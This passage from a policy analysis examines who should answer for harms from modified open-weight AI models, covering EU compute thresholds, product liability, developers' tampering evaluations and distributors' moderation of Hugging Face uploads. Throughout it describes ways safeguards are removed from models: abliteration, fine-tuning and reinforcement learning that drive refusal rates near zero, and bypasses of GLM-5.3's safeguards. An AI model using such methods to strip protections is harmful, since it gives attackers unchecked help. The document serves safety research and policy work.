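Aviation may be a better comparison. A company that adds new wingtips to an existing type of aircraft needs a supplemental certificate, and to get one it must show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not only that the new part is sound. Minor changes get lighter treatment, and a very extensive redesign may need a new certificate. Fine-tuning also affects a model's behavior on unrelated subjects, so it makes sense to check the whole model. But aircraft are expensive, few and hard to hide, and an airline can recover the cost of a certificate over many years of flights. A volunteer who made an adapter for $15 won't pay thousands of dollars to certify it.

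Some rules for chemicals and food apply to the supplier. In the EU, a company that sells chemicals that can be used to make explosives must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious purchases. American makers of food additives must supply directions for safe use. Checking buyers works only if the supplier can refuse a sale, so it is more relevant to companies that control access to a model than to those who modify one.

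The EU's rule on tracing food would suit modifiers better. A food business must be able to name who supplied an ingredient and who received it, so that inspectors can trace contamination in both directions. A modifier could easily record the parent model and the change. Most models on Hugging Face lack such a record, so even this duty would help. The duty would have to stop at the first recipient, because the volunteer who publishes a small copy of Tern doesn't know who downloads it.

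### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act gives most of its duties for general-purpose models to the "provider", who develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

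For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. Suppose the clinic had adapted an 8-billion-parameter model instead of Tern, using 20,000 notes of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. It would need about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. If the original model trained on 15 trillion tokens, it took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. The clinic is about 500,000 times below the line. A processor that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the clinic's training in 20 minutes but would need 19 years to reach the threshold.

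The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. The rule therefore depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer, which here means more than 5 trillion tokens, or 10 billion consultation notes. The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data require more compute on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat people who modify large and small models unequally.

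Many developers don't disclose how much data they used. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, a fixed threshold applies: one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models, and one third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The clinic would still be about 70,000 times below the lower threshold. But that threshold is only about a seventh of the one based on this model's actual compute, so the rule would be stricter for the modifier if the original developer didn't disclose the information.

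A modifier who exceeds the threshold has duties only for the modification, including documenting the changes, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the new training data. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The reasoning is that so much training will change the model significantly and that the original provider could not have foreseen the new risks.

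The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it acknowledges in its guidelines that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It wanted to spare ordinary modifiers the burden and have a rule ready for when large modifications become common. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office mainly relies on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail. They may work with a known company, but an anonymous uploader is unlikely to take part in such discussions.

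The guidelines call the one-third rule "indicative", which leaves some room to go beyond it. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a highly capable model does so, however little compute it takes. The guidelines are not binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Even if the Court accepted that argument, the stranger might be outside the law if they upload models as a hobby, because putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

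### Whether compute tracks risk

The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. Removing the refusals from even a large model takes very little training, and weight editing can remove them without any training. Williams and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of compute thresholds, and add that a modifier could stop training just below the limit.

Training compute doesn't track a model's abilities much better. Williams and colleagues describe research by Tom Davidson and others on ways to improve a model after its main training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some of the other techniques, such as better prompts and added tools, don't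 change the weights, so a limit on training compute would never apply to them.

The threshold has practical advantages. A modifier can estimate the compute before training begins, and anyone who can afford a third of a large training run can probably afford the lawyer and testing team needed to comply. A compute threshold is sensible for duties such as summarising training data, since more training usually means more data to summarise, but it is a weak basis for safety duties.

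Hacker and Holweg illustrate the gap with an organisation that fine-tunes a highly capable model on hate speech. If modifiers never become providers, nobody has to assess the resulting model, because the original developer did not make the change and may not know about it. The one-third rule leaves the same gap unless the organisation trains on an enormous amount of hate speech. They would combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", in which the modifier considers whether the change creates a new risk or worsens an existing one. This addresses risk more directly than compute alone, but it relies on the modifier to answer honestly.

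What people do with a model can matter more than how they trained it. Under the AI Act, a company that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without any fine-tuning. Hacker and Holweg give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, notes that such changes of purpose are harder to judge for general-purpose AI because its intended purpose is less clear. Still, a rule based on use suits the clinic better than a compute limit, because the main danger comes from using the model on patients.

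A regulator could also measure how far the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) worked out how to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. Their preferred method scores the original and modified models on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences. If the total exceeds a chosen limit, the modified version counts as a new model.

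That method could get the clinic and the stranger the wrong way round. In an invented example, Tern scores 70, 60, 80 and 50. The stranger's copy scores 69, 60, 79 and 50, a total difference of 2. The clinic's adapter loses some general ability and scores 66, 57, 76 and 45, a difference of 16. With a limit of 10, only the clinic counts as having made a new model. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's risk can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest adding measures of what the model tends to do, but they leave this for later work.

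Their other method compares the two models' answers to individual questions and corrects for agreement by chance. If the questions cover dangerous subjects, it might detect missing refusals. However, both methods require testing every modified model, an expense that a compute threshold avoids. A developer also could not work out safe limits in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for bounding how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon.

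Williams and colleagues propose the knowing removal of safeguards as a trigger, which seems a better criterion for malicious use than any of these. It depends on the modifier's intent, which in many cases is not hard to establish, since people who remove refusals often advertise it. If they faced penalties, they would presumably stop advertising, and regulators would have to rely more on testing the models.

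### Paying for harm under the new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it took reasonable care. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can presume some of this when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a company's lost income.

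A person also counts as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. Where product safety law has its own test for a substantial modification, that test applies. Otherwise the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. No compute threshold applies, so a few minutes of fine-tuning could be enough.

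The word "foresee" may cause trouble, because any competent developer of an open-weight model foresees that a stranger will remove its refusals. If mentioning this in the risk assessment were enough for the change to count as foreseen, the change would not be substantial, and the developer's care would reduce the stranger's liability. A court could avoid that result by counting a change as foreseen only if the developer had planned for it and made it safe.

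Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a manufacturer under the directive, and vice versa. One test for both laws would be convenient, but if courts borrowed the one-third rule, hardly any modifier would be liable as a manufacturer. The test Hacker and Holweg prefer also takes risk into account.

The clinic in Wales is outside the EU, but a similar clinic in Ireland could become a manufacturer by putting its adapter into service. If the model then recommended a dangerous dose, the clinic could defend itself by showing that the defect lay in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence is hard to apply to a neural network, because a small change can affect every answer. Hacker and Holweg suggest keeping the base model and testing whether it makes the same mistake, which is easy with an adapter because the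 clinic can detach it. If the base model gave the dangerous dose in 2 of 1,000 runs and the adapted model in 40, the adapter would account for about 38 of the 40 errors. If both gave it in 40, the clinic would have a good argument that the developer was at fault.

Product liability is less suited to deliberate misuse. A model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network has done what its user wanted, so a court would have to decide whether the model is defective. The hospital could not recover its own losses under the directive, although an injured patient might have a claim.

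The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software supplied in exchange for money, or usually for personal data, does not qualify. A company that publishes weights as part of its business therefore can't assume it is exempt just because the download is free. It is also unclear whether weights without the training code or data count as open-source software. A hobbyist who gives away a model without refusals is more likely to be exempt, even if a victim can identify them. If a company builds that model into a product it sells, the company is liable as the manufacturer for defects in the model, so it has good reason to find out where the model came from and how it was modified.

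## Making the original developer responsible

A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals and gives the result away can avoid most rules for people who modify models. The company that trained the model is easier to find, and before publishing the weights it can still decide to withhold them. The argument for making original developers responsible is that a few of them could use that time to find the most harmful versions of their models that anyone else could make.

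### One test for many derivatives

Before releasing Tern, its developer can remove the refusals and train the model on dangerous subjects, as the stranger would, then measure what the result can do. If the most dangerous version the developer can make would give an attacker little help, the stranger's copy and private versions that no tester sees probably won't help much either.

Such a test is expensive, but its cost is spread over every derivative. If the developer spends $1 million testing a model with 10,000 derivatives, the test costs $100 per derivative, whereas running one model through the nine agent benchmarks costs $4,400.

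A tampering evaluation has to estimate V(b), the highest danger score that anyone could reach by modifying the model with a budget of b. An ordinary safety evaluation measures only the score of the released model, which may be far lower. In a tampering evaluation, testers make several modified versions and take the highest score among them, v. They may have missed a better method, so v can be lower than V(b), and Tse and colleagues overstate what tampering tests show when they describe them as giving upper bounds on a model's worst behaviour. The developer therefore needs a safety margin between v and the score at which it would refuse to publish.

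### How a tampering evaluation works

The tester first decides how much skill and what resources to assume the attacker has. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published tools; skilled developers, who can train adapters on one machine; professional teams, who can fine-tune the whole model; and well-resourced actors, who have money and expertise comparable to the original developer's. The tester should assume the most capable attacker likely to share a modified version, because once a professional team removes the safeguards and publishes the result, anyone can download it. Testing only against ordinary users would therefore be a mistake, even though they are the most numerous.

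Next, the tester modifies the model, at minimum by removing its refusals. In a stronger test, the tester also trains the model to be better at something dangerous. Nobody can try every method. Casper and colleagues point out that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, length and training algorithm, and that researchers don't yet know which variations they can safely skip.

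The tester then measures what each version can do when it has the tools a real attacker would give it. The tester should record refusals separately from failures caused by lack of ability.

Finally, the tester compares the results with what attackers can already get. If an equally dangerous model can already be downloaded, publishing another adds little risk. But a rule based only on this comparison would allow the danger to grow in small steps. Suppose a score of 60 would be unacceptable, the most dangerous open model scores 40, and a developer may publish anything that adds no more than 5 points. Seven releases that each add 3 points would all pass, and the last would score 61. The tester therefore also needs an absolute limit.

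### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in this way before releasing the model. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

They used OpenAI's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general ability. To make it more dangerous in biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on public and private biology questions. They also trained it to find errors that o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted into laboratory instructions. For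 hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

The table compares the biology version with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level, and with three open models from other companies. In biology, "High" means a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.

| Test | What the model had to do | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
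|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in procedures that experts had used but not put online | Worse | Clearly better |

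On four further tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the modified model did about as well as o3 on average. It scored 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The hacking version hardly improved. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The modified model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Repeated attempts would raise its score only slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts at each.

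OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach the High level in either field, and the company published the weights.

This was a serious test, because few attackers have OpenAI's training system or staff. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues did not modify those models and so probably underestimated how dangerous they already were. But their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try giving the model back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. The result applies to what an attacker could do in 2025, but the weights will still be available when better tools exist.

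METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the published review. METR made 17 recommendations, limited to what OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and OpenAI adopted 9. One change corrected ProtocolQA, which had been overestimating performance. The correction mattered because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts.

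METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not disclose them. Outsiders can therefore see the model's scores but not the score that would have stopped the release. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider an attacker with a larger budget. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the new weights for others to build on.

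### Who has published such tests since

Very few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported a tampering evaluation. The other nine developers may have run tests without publishing them.

*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a later example, from July 2026. The company trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on subjects including biology, chemistry and hacking. It found that they gave attackers no help beyond what existing open models offered. However, the account doesn't include scores or state the attacker's budget. It describes training the models to comply but not to become more capable, so the test was easier to pass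 than OpenAI's. Four outside organisations also examined Inkling before its release.

Tse and colleagues also call for such tests before an open release. Their framework, published in November 2026, is joint work by Z.ai and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. It uses Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice but gives no tampering results for that model, although GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking than gpt-oss was.

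### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

If a tampering evaluation finds a problem, the developer needs a remedy that others can't easily undo. The most promising is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two terms, such as "pathogen", from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version used a small AI classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

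The filtered models knew much less about the biology relevant to weapons, and on one form of the test they did no better than chance. The researchers then fine-tuned them on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps, where each step adjusts the weights once after a small batch of examples. The filtered models were still substantially resistant to learning the subject, while safeguards added after training failed in less than a tenth as many steps.

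Ten thousand steps are not much work for an attacker. They covered about 300 million tokens, so the earlier formula for training compute gives 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The processor in the clinic example would finish in about nine hours. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be harder to get than computing power. The public dataset they used cost its makers more than $200,000, including the accompanying tests, and a truly dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise.

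An attacker can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the documents.

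Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear difference in biology performance between gpt-oss and a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The remaining half may have been enough to learn from.

Filtering training data is better suited to dangers that depend on specialised facts. Much of the knowledge needed for biological weapons comes from specific experiments, and a developer can leave out the documents that describe them. A tendency to write abuse or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such facts, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not reliably prevent it.

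Another difficulty with hacking is that attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, but the model also became much better at exploiting them. In Z.ai's own tests, it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor. This gain was bigger than Z.ai had intended, according to the news report *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. To prevent it, Z.ai might have had to give up training that also made the model useful to defenders.

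### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer can also try to make the safeguards themselves hard to remove. One approach is to simulate an attack during training. The developer takes the current weights, θ, applies a short burst of harmful fine-tuning to get altered weights, θ′, and then adjusts θ to reduce

L(θ) + λR(θ′)

L measures how far the model is from being safe and useful, R is a penalty for bad behaviour after the simulated attack, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The developer tries to find weights from which an attacker can make little progress. In other versions, the developer tries to make the model useless if someone trains it to do harm.

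The developer has to choose the length of the simulated attack before release, but a real attacker can keep going. Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked the same defences, even the best held for only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

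In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six recent defences on four open models by simply continuing the attack. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The defences partly succeeded in some cases. One kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks made a model more harmful only by making it less capable. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) still treats resistance to tampering as an open research question.

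Weak resistance might at least keep honest modifiers, such as the clinic, from removing refusals by accident, but the evidence so far is discouraging. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the defence that disrupts internal activity quickly stopped working. The effect of filtering lasted because the new text did not contain the biology that had been filtered out.

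### Releasing a model in stages

A developer who can't make safeguards last can still control when the weights become public. Thinking Machines proposes that selected defenders first use the model on the developer's servers to find and repair weaknesses. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune it there, and safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access next, and the developer would release the weights last, if at all. Until it releases them, the developer can see misuse and cut people off.

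Z.ai tried a short version of this with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls. According to Axios, selected security partners got access in controlled environments, and Z.ai offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with one of its GLM models. Z.ai released the weights on 4 September, three weeks after the announcement.

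Three weeks was enough time to run tests and warn some software makers, but probably not enough for most users to install fixes. The work on safeguards also had little lasting effect, since Anthropic's researchers later used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards in most attempts.

Tse and colleagues offer a more general rule that sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a "green" model in full if the risk is acceptable even after others maliciously fine-tune it. A "yellow" model should have a restricted or staged release, and the developer should suspend the release of a "red" one. They would set the danger thresholds lower than for closed models, because more people can modify an open model and nobody can monitor them. They also consider how well society could withstand an attack.

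This structure is sensible, but it doesn't specify how good at hacking a model must be to count as yellow or red, or which zone GLM-5.3 was in. If GLM-5.3 was yellow in August and safe to publish in September, either its safeguards had become durable or the world had become better defended. The experiments above make the first unlikely. The safety of a staged release therefore depends mostly on what defenders do with the time it gives them, and the developer should have evidence of their progress before moving to the next stage.

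### How long defenders have

Defenders already have some warning, because open models usually match closed ones only after a delay. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models released from January to September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

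AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. This agrees with CAISI's assessment. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Each run cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for Opus.

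The estimate has some limits. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the results apply only to hacking. AISI also did not predict whether open models would match the large jump Claude Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly matched it by September in Anthropic's test on Chrome's JavaScript engine.

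Progress can also be sudden. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3, then a leading open model, could not fully take control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. With their safeguards off, the best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks.

If defenders would otherwise have had four to seven months, Z.ai's three-week delay gave them between a tenth and a sixth more time. A developer acting alone can't extend that period for long, because a competitor may publish a similar model.

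### What developers cannot foresee, and what they might not publish

Original developers do well on the control, knowledge and number-of-actors criteria used for modifiers, at least until they release a model. The few companies that train the most capable models have staff who can test them, and they know more than anyone else about the training data.

Developers know much less about what will happen to a model later. Williams and colleagues argue that a developer probably cannot predict or reduce the risk from every possible modification. Tern's developer could discover that the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but not that an adapter trained on Welsh notes will misread a dose. A duty to test before release therefore works well for dangerous abilities already in the base model but poorly for mistakes that a modifier introduces.

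Making developers pay for all the harm that derivatives cause would discourage some useful releases. Suppose publishing Tern would earn its developer $2 million, give other people $50 million in benefits and cause $10 million in expected harm. Society would be $42 million better off, but a developer who had to pay for the harm would lose $8 million, so it would keep the weights private. If the developer had to pay for harm only when it had failed to run a competent tampering evaluation or act on the results, its costs would be far lower.

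The original developer's duty has to include looking for dangers. If developers only had to act on dangers they already knew about, the legally safest choice would be not to test. Outside testers also need to know in advance what result would stop a release, which METR could not find out from OpenAI.

Developers in other countries are harder to hold responsible. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and argues that an American ban would leave the rest of the world using Chinese models without making them safer. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. This would reward careful release instead of punishing all release, though the result would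 depend on how strict the safety standard was. American models could also replace only those Chinese models that were no better or cheaper.

### European law and the bills in Congress

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market is its provider, even if the developer is based outside the EU. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the usual technical documentation, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not the weights are open.

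Some of these duties make little sense for a published model. Protecting the weights from theft matters only until anyone can download them. The Act also doesn't explicitly require adversarial testing to include changing the weights, which is the most important risk for an open model, so a developer might test only with hostile prompts.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. These shared provisions do not distinguish open models from closed ones. The difference would matter in practice, because the government could order a company to switch off a hosted model but could not recall published weights.

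The MONITOR Act would have the greatest effect on open releases, because it would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. For open weights that approval would be final, so the regulator would need tampering evaluation results first. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Anyone thinking of publishing weights would care a great deal whether this liability covered the actions of models that someone else had modified.

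The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. The original version, from July 2026, set requirements based on developer size, including independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developer size is an awkward test for open models, because a small company can download a large model and make it more dangerous with further training.

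Any of these laws could stop an American company from publishing a model, but none could stop Z.ai from publishing one in China. To keep a foreign model away from American users, the government would have to act against whoever offered them the download.

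## Making distributors responsible

Hugging Face is the main distributor of open-weight models. A regulator could supervise it far more easily than the thousand or more accounts there that remove refusals from models. How much this would help depends on what a distributor can learn about a model and what it does with that information.

### What a distributor can see

In the Tern example, the site could see that a week-old account had uploaded a 17 GB file described as a model that never refuses, and that 4,000 people had downloaded it. The site could also work out by comparing weights that the file came from Tern, even if the stranger had not said so.

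The site could not see what any of those 4,000 people did next. GitHub, a software-sharing site that also carries some models, told Australia's online safety regulator that it could not detect the misuse of a model without running the model itself. The regulator later released GitHub's letters (eSafety, 2026). GitHub was trying to avoid regulation, but its point is true of any site that only offers downloads.

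Hugging Face also lets people run models in a web browser through demonstrations called Spaces, where it could see more of how the models are used. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) set up image-editing Spaces that returned only error messages, and logged 1,081 requests in a week. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor. The researchers also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video, and found that only 3% checked the output for explicit content and none checked the request.

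Hugging Face has reportedly said that it would not be technically possible to filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. In a letter of 30 July, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked the company to explain why. A single filter may well be hard to build, because outside authors wrote the code for most of the 1.5 million Spaces, but the company could still require each author to include a filter.

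### How sites began to moderate models

The first important cases came before model-hosting sites had rules for them. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes one from 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan forum known for far-right hate. He let the model post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Three days later, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version. Staff eventually blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

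Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and a kind of content. It can memorise parts of its training data, and if a simple prompt retrieves an illegal text or image, a site that hosts the model may be as liable as if it hosted a compressed copy of the original. As a tool, the same model could help researchers detect hate speech or help someone produce it. A moderator can usually tell whether a photograph breaks a rule by looking at it, but can't tell from a file of weights how people will use the model.

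The other two sites in the study had similar difficulties. GitHub had written policies on hacking tools that serve both attackers and defenders, and then had to deal with models for making deepfakes. Users of Civitai, a site for image-generation models, made non-consensual sexual images and copied protected characters or styles. Gorwa and Veale concluded in 2023 that such sites were regulating themselves because neither platform law nor AI law clearly covered them.

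Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) expanded the company's rules, but enforcement has been uneven. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that the company had removed models that imitated Xi singing but left similar models of Joe Biden online.

The most serious lapses involve sexual images of real people. In July 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that Hugging Face had removed some but not all of the models on a list the journalists sent, and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. A year later, Shakeel Hashim's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, also in Transformer, found one user offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nude images of public figures, including sitting members of Congress. The tools were small adapters for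 an image model that people mainly use for pornography. Most of the uploaders from the earlier investigation still seemed to have accounts.

The company's policy forbids sexual content made without consent, and the tools' purpose was explicit, so a vague rule can't explain this. A site with three million repositories will overlook some files, but the company chose to let known repeat offenders keep their accounts.

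### How many models have had their safeguards removed

Language models that don't refuse requests are harder to judge, and their number is growing quickly. In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted more than 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights to suppress the internal activity that leads to a refusal. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the site had more than 6,500 models with that label or a similar one by July, or about one repository in 450.

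These counts depend on labels, so they miss any model whose uploader doesn't advertise the change. They also count repackaged copies separately. The study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had to search 8,608 repositories to identify and track such models.

The altered models appear to have many users. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing refusals, said that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). That is about 3,700 downloads per model on average. These figures may overstate the number of users, because Weidmann was describing the success of his own software and one person can download a model many times. But even if there were only one user for every ten downloads, users would far outnumber the people likely to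 remove a model's refusals themselves.

### A model without refusals and a model designed for harm

Hugging Face's policy prohibits content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems, according to a copy in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. A model that has simply stopped refusing requests does not obviously break that rule.

GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* also restricts projects by purpose, banning those that are designed for, or encourage, making child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual sexual images. GitHub judges a project by its configuration, marketing, documentation and links, and by the help its maintainers give users. This would easily catch an adapter named after an actress and built for a pornographic model. It is much less effective against a language model that answers every question, because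 the documentation may describe the model only in those terms.

In early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered other models as unrestricted, including another altered GLM-5.3 that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Other accounts advertised models for offensive hacking, including one whose makers said it had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one of these models.

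If a site judges models mainly by their marketing, an uploader can delete a few words from the description and republish the same weights, which are just as dangerous as before. Such a rule still helps, because people searching for attack tools will find fewer of them.

Weidmann says that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of Stokel-Walker's report, adds that Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate weaknesses, but says the models also naturally attract "the bad guys". Woodward thinks determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but that offering the result to everyone is a different matter.

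Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't justify the risk, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish how abliteration works, feels "a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing all their safeguards.

Weidmann is right that removing refusals adds no dangerous knowledge and doesn't prove bad intent. But the harm depends on who downloads the model, whatever its maker intended. Of the applications 10a Labs found built on such models, a quarter were openly malicious and the rest were ambiguous, so the findings don't show whether most of the demand is legitimate. Woodward's distinction is more useful to a distributor. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. A criminal gang could easily afford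 that, but it would deter many people who might download a free copy out of curiosity or spite.

A site could base its rule on what a model can do, since a capable model without refusals is much more dangerous than a weak one. Derivatives mostly keep their parent's abilities, so the site would not have to test each one. It would need to know the derivative's parent, whether the refusals were gone, and which base models a competent tester such as CAISI had found dangerous. An uploader could not evade this rule by rewriting the model's description.

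The rule would also restrict the models that security researchers find most useful. It would remove only part of the danger, because simple techniques usually get past the original GLM-5.3's safeguards.

### Possible duties, from the lightest to the heaviest

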